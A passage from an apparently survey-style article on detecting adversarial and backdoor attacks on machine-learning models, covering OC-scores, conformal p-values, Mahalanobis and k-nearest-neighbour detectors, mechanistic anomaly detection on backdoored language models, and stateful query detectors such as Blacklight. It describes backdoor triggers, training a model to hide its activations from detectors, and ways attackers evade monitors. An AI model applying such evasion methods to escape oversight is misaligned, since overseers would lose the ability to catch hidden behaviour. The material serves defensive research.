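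These are strong results for research, but an area of 0.90 still means that the detector ranks an ordinary decision as more suspicious than an attack in one pair out of ten. The experiments don't show how good a detector has to be, which Devos and colleagues say depends on the use. They also say that choosing a threshold is difficult in practice.

The area under the curve fell only slightly when the reference set was cut to a tenth of the correctly classified training examples, which left 342 rows on one dataset. But the area under the curve is an average over all test examples, so it may hide a loss for small groups such as the farmers.

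A smaller set saves time, because the work grows with the number of trees times the number of rows. If no tree has more than 256 leaves, each leaf number fits in one byte, and an ordinary processor can compare 32 rows at once. The bank's 200,000 approvals and 50 trees would take 10 million bytes. In the 2022 experiments, computing one OC-score took 0.002 to 0.97 milliseconds on average, depending on the dataset. The local outlier factor took up to 7.2 milliseconds, and on the largest dataset it needed 55 minutes of preparation, compared with about four seconds for the OC-score.

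### Why low confidence misses the larger attacks

Ambiguity was the strongest rival, and on the smallest attacks it was excellent. The formula is

$$\text{ambiguity}(x)=1-|2p-1|$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to one of two answers. Ambiguity is 1 when the model is undecided at 0.5, and 0 when it is certain. The smallest change that flips an answer moves the input just across the model's boundary between the two, where the model has little confidence.

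An attacker who changes the input a little more can push it well past the boundary. On the phoneme dataset, mean ambiguity was 0.017 for ordinary inputs (average confidence about 0.99), 0.68 for the closest attacks (about 0.66) and only 0.008 for the largest (about 0.996). The model was more confident about the largest attacks than about ordinary inputs, so a detector that flags ambiguous decisions ranked ordinary inputs as more suspicious than those attacks.

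The later experiments separated attacks that leave the model unsure from those that leave it confident. For XGBoost, Devos and colleagues report these average areas under the curve:

| Score | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53 | 0.60 |

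A bank could reasonably monitor both ambiguity and the OC-score, since ambiguity takes almost no computation and detects the low-confidence attacks slightly better.

The two general outlier detectors did little better than chance on the low-confidence attacks because those inputs were hardly outliers. In the 2022 experiments, the median of the smallest successful changes to XGBoost's inputs was between 0.14 and 3.2 per cent of a feature's range. If incomes in the log run from 0 to 200,000 euros, half a per cent of the range is 1,000 euros. An application changed by that much is still close to ordinary applications, even though it reaches an unusual set of leaves.

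General detectors work better when the attacker has to make larger changes. GROOT's trees are harder to fool, so attacks on them lie further from ordinary data. On the high-confidence attacks against GROOT, the local outlier factor reached 0.90, close to the OC-score's 0.93.

### From a score to a p-value

An OC-score of 31 means little to a loan officer who doesn't know how ordinary applications score. The bank can make it readable by ranking it against the scores of $n$ past decisions that it has set aside for the purpose:

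$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of set-aside scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose the bank sets aside 999 approvals and four of them score 31 or more. The new decision then gets a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. The new decision itself counts in both numbers, so the p-value can never be zero. With 99 set-aside decisions, even the strangest new decision can't get a p-value below 0.01.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this method, which belongs to a family of statistical techniques called conformal methods. The paper uses scores that are low for outliers, so its formula counts the past scores that are at least as low as the new one. The formula works with any anomaly score, and it guarantees that an honest decision gets a p-value of 0.005 or less with a probability of at most 0.5 per cent. The chance that a decision is an attack also depends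 on how common attacks are, so a p-value of 0.005 does not mean that this chance is 99.5 per cent.

The guarantee requires the $n+1$ scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A new honest decision's score is then as likely to take the top rank as any other rank. Independent draws from an unchanging population are exchangeable. Only the honest decisions have to be exchangeable, as *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) makes explicit for a similar test, and the attacks can follow any pattern.

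A bank can break the condition unknowingly if it ranks new scores against those of the reference rows themselves. Each reference row has a distance of zero from itself, so almost every legitimate new application looks extreme. The set-aside decisions must therefore be in neither the training data nor the reference set. They should also include the model's ordinary mistakes. If the bank sets aside only decisions it has confirmed as correct, new applications on which the model makes such mistakes may receive p-values that are too low. A change in the kind of people who apply also breaks the condition, although *ConfHit* (2026) cites methods that adjust p-values for some such changes.

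Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of decisions a bank might have set aside. Bates and colleagues point out that this average is of little use to someone who has only one such set. If a bank flags every decision with a p-value of 0.01 or less and has 999 set-aside scores without ties, its false-alarm rate is 1 per cent on average. But about one bank in ten would have a rate below 0.54 or above 1.57 per cent, and it would keep that rate for as long as it used the same set. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of users, such as 95 per cent, but it misses more outliers in some cases.

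Because all the p-values depend on the same set-aside scores, they are also slightly correlated. This can raise the false-alarm rate when a bank combines them to test whether a batch of decisions contains an attack. When the set-aside group is large and the batch is three times its size, a standard combination method that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gives one 20.5 per cent of the time.

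Unnoticed attacks among the set-aside decisions usually suppress alarms. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that such outliers tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of later decisions. The result assumes that nobody planted the outliers on purpose. If the outliers score lower than honest decisions, the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit.

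### Attackers who know about the detector

All the attacks in the OC-score experiments targeted only the model. An attacker who knows that the bank also compares leaves can look for an application that gets approved and stays close to past approvals. Detectors for neural networks have done badly against such attackers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and defeated all of them by attacking the detector along with the model. Some failed even against attackers who did not know which defence was in use.

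That history is a reason for caution about trees, though it doesn't prove that the OC-score would fail in the same way. The attacker needs a good idea of which leaf combinations are in the reference set. In the extreme case, he copies one completely and scores zero. His application then passes exactly the same tests as an honest one, but to achieve this he may have to invent a much higher income rather than exaggerate his true income by 1,000 euros. The larger lie is easier to catch if the bank checks payslips, but otherwise the detector does little to hinder him.

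Devos and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inspire new ways of building adversarial inputs, and in the later version they expect better defences to lead to better counter-attacks. There seems to be no published test of the OC-score against an attacker who targets it directly, so its results are best read as performance against attackers who don't know about it.

Recent research on tree models has mostly tested how easily they can be fooled. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) attacked a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect malicious network traffic. The attack altered the features of malicious connections within a set limit, using the model's outputs to guide the changes. Even when the limit allowed large changes, the models still detected 99.8 and 99.3 per cent of the altered connections. A search designed for trees got only slightly more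 connections past them, and the researchers write that they had not expected trees to be so robust.

Results on phishing data were less reassuring. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), an XGBoost model trained to detect phishing scored 0.372 on a measure of robustness, while a random forest scored 0.769. Retraining the XGBoost model with added altered examples, equal in number to a quarter of the original training set, raised its score to 0.755. A bank with a fragile model can therefore make it much more robust by retraining it before adding a detector. The attacks that still succeed may then need changes large enough for a general outlier detector to flag.

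Some detectors for tree models do not rely on distance to past decisions. *Extending XReason* (2025) describes one for XGBoost and LightGBM, another widely used tree method. The detector finds a minimal set of features that is enough to explain the model's decision, changes the input slightly, and estimates the probability of an attack from how much the explanation changes. If a bank ran it alongside the OC-score, an attacker who knew about both would have to find an input that reaches familiar leaves and has a stable explanation.

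## Comparing a model's internal activity with earlier decisions

The bank could compare leaves because its model consisted of decision trees. Suppose it switches to a neural network, which approves two applications, each with a confidence of 0.91. The first applicant has a good income and few debts. The second has heavy debts but wrote "for a blue garden shed" as the purpose of the loan, and someone has tampered with the training data so that the network approves any application with those words. Security researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor and the words that activate it a trigger. The log records the same output and confidence for both applications, although the network reached them in different ways.

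A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the layer before it into a new list. A unit called a neuron computes each number in the new list, and that number is the neuron's activation for the input. The first layer works on the application itself, and the last produces the scores for "approve" and "refuse". If the bank stores the activations with each decision record, it gets an extra matrix for every layer, with one row per decision and one column per neuron. It can then compare the activations for the shed application with those for earlier approvals.

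### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean activations of each class and measured how far a new input's activations were from them. A straight-line distance is a poor measure here because many neurons rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with a covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how each pair of columns varies together. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $\mu_c$ the mean for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, the squared distance is

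$$D_c(x)^2=(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two neurons have activations that average 5 and 3 in past approvals. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is above its average, the other usually is too. One new application produces activations of 7 and 5, and another produces 7 and 1. Both are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation, so it is 2.11 for the first application but 6.32 for the second, in which one neuron is far above its average and the other far below.

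Lee and colleagues measured the distance to the closest class, even if the network had predicted a different one. At the bank, this could hide an attack, because an approved application would seem ordinary if its activations were close to those of a typical refusal. The bank can avoid this by measuring the distance to the mean of the class the network chose.

The full detector also nudged each input towards the nearest class before measuring, and combined the distances from several layers. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, received pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of ordinary photographs passed, the plain distance detected 54.5 per cent of the house numbers and the full detector detected 96.4 per cent.

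For adversarial images made with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the area under the ROC curve was 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier method. However, the detector had used examples of the same attack to learn how to weight the layers. When it learned from a simpler attack instead, the area fell to 0.939. For another attack, DeepFool, the same change lowered it from 0.916 to 0.781. A bank rarely has examples of the next attack it will face, so the lower figures are a better guide to how the detector would perform there, although even those come from attacks that did not target the detector.

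Later tests, mostly on unusual inputs that nobody had manipulated, found several weaknesses. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the method often fails on inputs that closely resemble the training data. It proposes relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the overall mean of all classes. According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this version is less effective when there are many columns, because the correlations are hard to estimate. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs of columns, and a bank could not reliably estimate that many correlations from a few hundred confirmed approvals.

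*On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) showed, in experiments on medical images, that the best layer for detecting an unusual input depends on the kind of anomaly, and that the last hidden layer, the usual choice, could be a poor one. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis score depends heavily on the overall size of the activations, so it can miss unusual inputs with small activations. Scaling the activations for every input to the same overall size before computing the score largely solved this problem.

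### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A mean describes a class poorly if its members form separate groups, as salaried applicants and farmers may do. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared each new input with individual training examples instead. At every layer, their method finds the $k$ examples with the most similar activations and looks up their labels. It then counts how many of these labels, over all layers, differ from a candidate label $j$:

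$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda: i\neq j\}\right|$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ the collection of labels found at layer $\lambda$. Suppose the bank's network has three layers and $k$ is 5. The shed application's neighbours include five refusals at the first layer, three at the second and none at the third, so the count for "approve" is 8 out of 15. An ordinary approval might have a count of 1.

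An adversarial input made by slightly changing an ordinary one should show a similar pattern. The change is small, so the early layers still place the input near examples of its original class. Each layer then magnifies the change, until the last layers place the input in the wrong class.

The method converts each count into a p-value in the same way as for the OC-score. Its answer is the label with the highest p-value, and Papernot and McDaniel call that p-value the answer's credibility. They tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, with $k = 75$ and either 750 or 850 set-aside examples. Using the method's answer instead of the network's changed the accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. For distorted images and images from unknown classes, credibility was below 10 per cent, while the network's own confidence was between 20 and 50 per cent. Investigators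 can also examine the neighbours. For example, a loan officer can open the past applications that the network processed most similarly to the current one.

*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) found that the method had poor robustness to attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy also grew sharply in the deeper layers. Training the network on adversarial images made the method much more robust but lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.34 per cent. These figures measure how often the method gives the right label, not how often it would raise an alarm. But if the attacked input's neighbours also have the wrong label, there is less disagreement for the detector to find.

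### Asking for the reason behind a decision

Both methods look for unusual activations or neighbours. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed checking whether a model made a decision for the same reasons as its decisions in a trusted set. The input's appearance doesn't settle this, because a model can process a strange-looking input normally or use an abnormal mechanism on an ordinary-looking one.

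In one example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. In the trusted set, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but this time because a robber will replace the real one with a fake. The prediction looks the same, so a detector has to establish whether the usual explanation still applies.

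The proposal includes a cautious rule for deciding this. Suppose an analysis of the bank's network attributes 70 per cent of trusted approvals to a steady salary, 25 per cent to savings, 4 per cent to a guarantor and 1 per cent to a mechanism nobody understands. The bank believes bad reasons account for at most 2 per cent of these approvals, so any set of reasons that covers at least 98 per cent could be the complete set of good ones. Salary, savings and guarantor together cover 99 per cent, so the unexplained mechanism may be bad, and the bank flags approvals that depend on it. The reasons other than the guarantor cover only 96 per cent, so the guarantor must be a good reason.

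A real network does not come with such a list. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, said it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding explanations for a model's behaviour might be impossible. Most experiments therefore use substitutes for explanations, such as the distance between activations. The center recommended backdoors as a test case because the experimenter knows which inputs trigger the abnormal mechanism.

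### Experiments with quirky language models

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes another test case, which the research group created in 2023. The group trained "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the two modes can produce the same output in different ways.

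Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were responding only to the absence of the name Alice. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set contained hard questions with the 12 other names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to treat hard questions with Alice-like names as normal, even though both the difficulty and the names differed from the trusted set. On most tasks, detection was harder with the additional names, often much harder.

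The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on topics ranging from arithmetic to city populations, and excluded cases where a model had not learned the quirk. Mahalanobis distance gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer and 0.790 where they differed. Activations can therefore reveal a difference that is absent from the output, though the detectors may have been responding to the kind of name rather than the reasoning.

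Results differed greatly between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect. On city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than chance. That task had an unintended flaw for both models, since the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. The detectors also averaged only 0.528 for Llama on judging the sentiment of a text, although Llama had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on that task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the results for Llama discouraging and linked them to the smaller distance between Llama's average activations for Alice and for Bob.

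Running several detectors side by side would have limited benefit. The results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so the two methods tended to fail on the same tasks and at the same layers. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which estimates how the output would change if part of the network's activity were different. Its results were less correlated with the others, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that none of its new mechanistic methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

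The detector worked better when given a batch of unlabelled test questions. The best such method averaged 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. A bank could give the detector a month of decisions at once, but it would then find an attack only after paying out the loan.

### Changing the network slightly

An attacker who trains or retrains the model can also teach it to hide its activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore developed a method that does not compare activations. It makes many copies of the network, each with small changes to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It then measures how strongly each copy still favours the original network's output for the new input and for each trusted input. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that weakens one should tend to weaken the other.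 The method correlates the new input's measurements with those of each trusted input across the copies, then averages the correlations. A low average indicates an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must depend on weights that barely affect ordinary decisions, since otherwise it would damage normal performance and routine tests would expose it. They confirmed this pattern in a small network with about 12,500 weights, but caution that larger models may differ.

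They then planted three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The first responded to a fixed tag in the prompt, and the second to a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The third also used a tag, but its training penalised any detectable difference between ordinary and triggered activations. All three made the model reply with the same hostile sentence. The table gives the area under the ROC curve after the longest training.

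| Detector | Fixed tag | Software engineer | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| New method | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance was little better than chance when the model had to infer the trigger from context. The new method was nearly perfect on all three backdoors. However, these tests are easier than the bank's problem of two identical approvals, because a fixed hostile sentence is also easy to spot in the output.

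Tests on images come closer, because the backdoor produces an ordinary label such as "airplane". Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the best other method. For each method that judges individual inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result, which an operator can't do without knowing which inputs are attacks.

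### Costs and access

Early layers can have tens of thousands of neurons. If the bank stores 20,000 activations for each of its 200,000 approvals at four bytes per activation, one layer takes up 16 gigabytes, compared with 10 megabytes for the leaves of its 50 trees. Mahalanobis distance needs much less space once the bank has computed the means and the covariance matrix, which together take up about a megabyte for a layer of 512 neurons. Deep k-nearest neighbours needs the individual rows and must search them for every new decision. Approximate search makes this practical for very large collections. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a system that searched more than a billion images for neighbours, although the system used them to classify images, not to raise alarms.

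Keenan and colleagues' method needs less storage but far more computation. In their image experiments, they changed the weights slightly over 2,000 steps and ran every new input through the altered network at each step. They suggest first using an activation detector that needs little computation, then applying their method only to the suspicious cases. This would not work well for the software-engineer backdoor, because a first detector that is barely better than chance would have to flag almost all ordinary decisions as suspicious to avoid missing many attacks.

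Activation records are also valid for only one version of the model. Retraining can change what each neuron responds to, so column 17 in version 4.2 may be unrelated to column 17 in version 4.3. The bank has to recompute the activations after each update, as it does with the leaves of its trees.

A bank that rents a closed model from another company usually can't use these methods, because it receives only the model's outputs, not its activations or weights. It could run the same texts through an open model and store that model's activations, but those wouldn't show how the rented model reached its decision. The provider could run the detector itself and return a score, but the bank would have to trust that score.

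### New reasons that are harmless

A new mechanism can be harmless. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but an AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Similarly, if the bank's network learned to recognise reliable students but the trusted set contains none, the detector may treat their approvals like the one for the garden shed.

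The center argues that an AI system limited to familiar mechanisms could still find solutions that no human would think of, and that for some purposes it is enough to flag a new situation and have someone examine it. At a bank, for example, a loan officer can review the first few students' applications. Once the officer has cleared enough of them, the bank can compute a separate mean for students and add it to the baseline, much as Lee and colleagues added new classes to a classifier without retraining the network. But a review takes time, and the center concedes that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous.

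The answer the center considers most important is to use several signs of the same fact. Suppose the diamond also rests on a pressure plate. If the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. To get the same readings after stealing the diamond, a robber has to tamper with both devices. A detector that could tell whether both readings came from the diamond's presence would accept the defence and flag the tampering. The center thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set the idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

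## Finding attacks spread over many queries

The detectors described so far judge each decision separately and treat distance from past decisions as a warning sign. They can miss a fraudster who keeps adjusting a refused loan application until the model approves it, because each version may look ordinary. His applications stand out only because they are so similar to one another, so to catch him the bank has to raise an alarm when a new application is too close to earlier ones.

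### Why the attacker sends so many similar queries

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would affect the output most, but one who sees only "approve" or "refuse" has to find this out by trial and error. If he adds 200 euros to the stated income and the model still refuses, he can't tell whether he is any closer to an approval. He learns more by sending many slightly different versions and noting which ones change the answer.

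*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why such queries lie close together. The attacker moves in small steps, and before each step he must test random points around his current version to choose its direction. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired photographs.

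### Stateful detection

Chen and colleagues proposed detecting this search instead of the finished adversarial input. Their method is a form of stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. They designed it for an image-recognition service whose users have accounts and receive only a label, not a confidence score.

The service keeps a history buffer of each account's recent queries. A small neural network called an encoder turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and the service stores the list, because storing the picture itself would take up space and create a privacy risk. Comparing these lists is also more reliable than measuring distance in pixels, because a slight rotation changes many of a picture's pixels even though it still shows the same dog.

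Training teaches the encoder to ignore such changes by minimising

$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\left(0,\ m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\right)$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and an altered version of it, while $e_j$ and $e_n$ are those of two different pictures. The first term pulls the altered version towards the original. The second separates different pictures until they are at least a distance $m$ apart.

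When a new query $x$ arrives, the detector encodes it, finds its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_k$ in the account's buffer, and takes the mean distance:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_i)\|$$

It raises an alarm if this mean falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1 per cent of the training pictures if they all arrived as queries in random order.

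A bank could apply the same rule to the scaled columns of its matrix. Suppose $k$ is 3, the threshold is 0.1, and a fraudster who has sent the same application with incomes of 38,500, 38,700 and 38,900 euros now tries 39,100. If income has a standard deviation of 10,000 euros, the distances to the earlier versions are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Their mean is 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the bank gets an alarm. When a car dealer submits applications for different customers, the distances from a new application to three earlier ones might be 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and their mean of 1.2 is well above the threshold.

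Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 50. A larger $k$ allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, which forces the attacker to space his queries more widely, but the gain levels off at about 50. A larger $k$ also delays the first possible alarm, because the detector can't raise one until the buffer holds $k$ queries. After an alarm, the service clears the buffer and closes the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries to keep the attacker from learning which query triggered the alarm.

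The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against two attacks, each run until it succeeded. One attack, which follows the boundary between two answers, averaged 14,720 queries and 288 alarms per success. The other, which estimates the best direction from random samples, averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 alarms. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, even the first attack requires nearly 300 accounts to produce one adversarial picture.

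Both results equal about one alarm per 51 queries. This is close to the design's maximum, because the detector needs 50 new queries to refill its buffer after each alarm.

### Blacklight

Closing accounts does little to stop an attacker who can easily open new ones. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those of all users, without identifying the sender. It compares short fingerprints made from hashes because comparing the pictures themselves would be too slow. Li and colleagues took 23 minutes to check one ImageNet picture against a million others.

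Blacklight hashes small, overlapping pieces of a picture, because any small change would completely alter a hash of the whole picture. It first rounds the colour values, which run from 0 to 255, to steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then arranges the values in one row and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and produces 3,053 hashes, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them.

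Blacklight keeps the 50 largest of these hashes as the picture's fingerprint. Hashes look random, so this works like drawing a random sample of pieces, except that the same picture always gives the same sample. If 90 per cent of the pieces in two pictures match, roughly 90 per cent of the hashes in their fingerprints will match too. Blacklight raises an alarm when a new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one. It mixes a secret random value into every hash, so an outsider can't calculate the fingerprints.

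The fingerprints of a million queries take about 2 gigabytes to store. Searching 100,000 of them takes a few milliseconds, and this time hardly grows as more are added.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German road signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The table shows the share of each attack's queries that Blacklight flagged and the average number of queries up to the first alarm. The Boundary attack is the boundary-following attack from the 2019 tests.

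| Dataset | Flagged, Boundary attack | Flagged, other four attacks | First alarm, Boundary attack | First alarm, other four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.6% | 98.3–99.9% | 19 | 2–6 |
| GTSRB | 64.0% | 98.0–100% | 22 | 2–6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 96.4–99.6% | 28 | 2–6 |
| ImageNet | 94.9% | 95.2–99.9% | 48 | 2–7 |

Because Blacklight flags so many of an attack's queries, the service can refuse to answer them. An honest user whose query is flagged by mistake then loses one answer instead of an account. With this response, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is weaker evidence for seven of the 20 combinations of attack and dataset, because fewer than half of the attacks in those combinations would have finished within that limit even without the refusals.

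Li and colleagues also tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2 per cent of the attack queries, and when the service rejected only those queries, between 78 and 100 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The detector raises at most one alarm per 51 queries, so it could not have flagged a much larger share. Chen and colleagues had designed it to close accounts, so the comparison mainly shows that it doesn't work well for rejecting single queries.

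### A more reliable measure of similarity

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) again uses an encoder, but keeps one store for all users. The encoder is CLIP, a large model that turns pictures into embeddings, trained further so that altered versions of the same picture get similar embeddings. Some of the alterations were adversarial, which makes the encoder harder to fool. AdvQDet raises an alarm if a new query's embedding is similar enough to any stored one.

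The service can then return its stored answer to the earlier query. An attacker learns nothing new from that, while an honest user who sends the same picture twice still gets a useful reply.

In tests with seven attacks on five datasets, AdvQDet detected 97 per cent of attacks within three queries and 99 per cent within five. It needed 2.66 queries on average, and no attack succeeded. Blacklight detected only 50 per cent within five queries, but on average only 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, because later detection can still stop an attack. For example, one attack on CIFAR-10 needed 265 queries to succeed without a defence, and Blacklight typically detected it after seven.

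The main results don't show how often AdvQDet flags honest queries. It needs about as much storage per query as Blacklight. Wang and colleagues estimate that a million users with 100 queries each would require about 191 gigabytes, or half that if the numbers were stored less precisely.

### Detecting attempts to copy the model

Some attackers try to copy the model by sending it thousands of inputs and training their own model on the answers. A competitor could sell access to the copy, and a fraudster could use it to practise attacks on the original.

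*PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier one from the same client that received the same answer. Among honest queries, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Copying attacks usually start with natural inputs and then alter them in steps of a controlled size to generate artificial ones, so certain distances occur far more often than a normal distribution would predict.

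Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean. It then calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which measures how well the remaining $n$ distances fit a normal distribution:

$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar d$ is their mean, and $a_i$ are constants that reflect how sorted values from a normal distribution would be spaced. $W$ is 1 for a perfect fit, and the detector raises an alarm if it falls below a threshold.

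On MNIST, a threshold of 0.96 caught all three attacks tested without a false alarm. It caught two after 120 and 130 queries, soon after they switched to artificial inputs. It caught the third, which began with 5,000 random inputs, after 5,560 queries.

Road signs were harder for the detector. A threshold of 0.87 caused no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. At 0.94 the detector caught all four but raised many false alarms about a simulated self-driving car that photographed each sign 30 times as it approached. *PRADA* says the method may not be reliable enough for every use.

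An attacker copying a model can also escape PRADA by querying it with ordinary photographs from another collection. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, queried a CIFAR-10 model with photographs from a related dataset, CIFAR-100, and found that $W$ was only slightly lower than for honest queries. Their own detector keeps a window of each account's latest queries and compares the mean and covariance of their features, class by class, with those of the training data. If an account looks malicious, the service answers with random labels, which spoil the copy. The method assumes that honest users' queries, overall, resemble the training data more than a copier's do.

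### Harmless near-duplicates

Honest users also send similar queries, and the car in the road-sign test is one example of this general problem. A security camera may send almost the same picture every second. At the bank, a customer who wants to know how much he can borrow may try 20 loan amounts on an otherwise identical form.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out how far such overlap limits detection. In the simplest case of their model, each query is a single number, and each honest query lies near a different whole number. The detector rounds every query to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query gave the same result. The attacker takes one query and adds random amounts with mean zero and standard deviation $\beta$. An altered query can escape when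 the added amount carries it past the halfway point to the next whole number. If $\alpha_{fp}$ is the false-alarm rate, the detection rate $\alpha_{det}$ can't exceed the following limit:

$$\alpha_{det}\le 1-2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)\right)(1-\alpha_{fp})$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 95.5 per cent for $\beta=0.25$, 68.6 per cent for $\beta=0.5$ and 38.9 per cent for $\beta=1$. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the limit for $\beta=0.5$ rises only to 71.4 per cent.

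For real images and more general measures of similarity, the limit also depends on the typical distance between harmless queries and on how much the encoding distorts distances. Near-duplicates, such as camera stills, reduce that typical distance, so a threshold low enough to let them pass may also let attack queries pass.

Hooda and colleagues checked the theory on samples of up to a million pictures from ImageNet and from TinyImages, a collection of very small pictures. They used the fingerprints of Blacklight and of PIHA, a similar detector. In every setting, a higher detection rate meant more false alarms, and wider spacing between attack queries made the trade-off worse. But wider spacing also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which way to change the picture, so spacing queries out to avoid detection weakens the attack.

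### Using the model's probabilities over time

The limit applies to detectors that use only similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original answer tends to shift over time. At the bank, the probability of a refusal might fall from 0.97 to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.81 as a fraudster refines his application. For stills from a fixed camera, the probability of the original answer should fluctuate without a trend.

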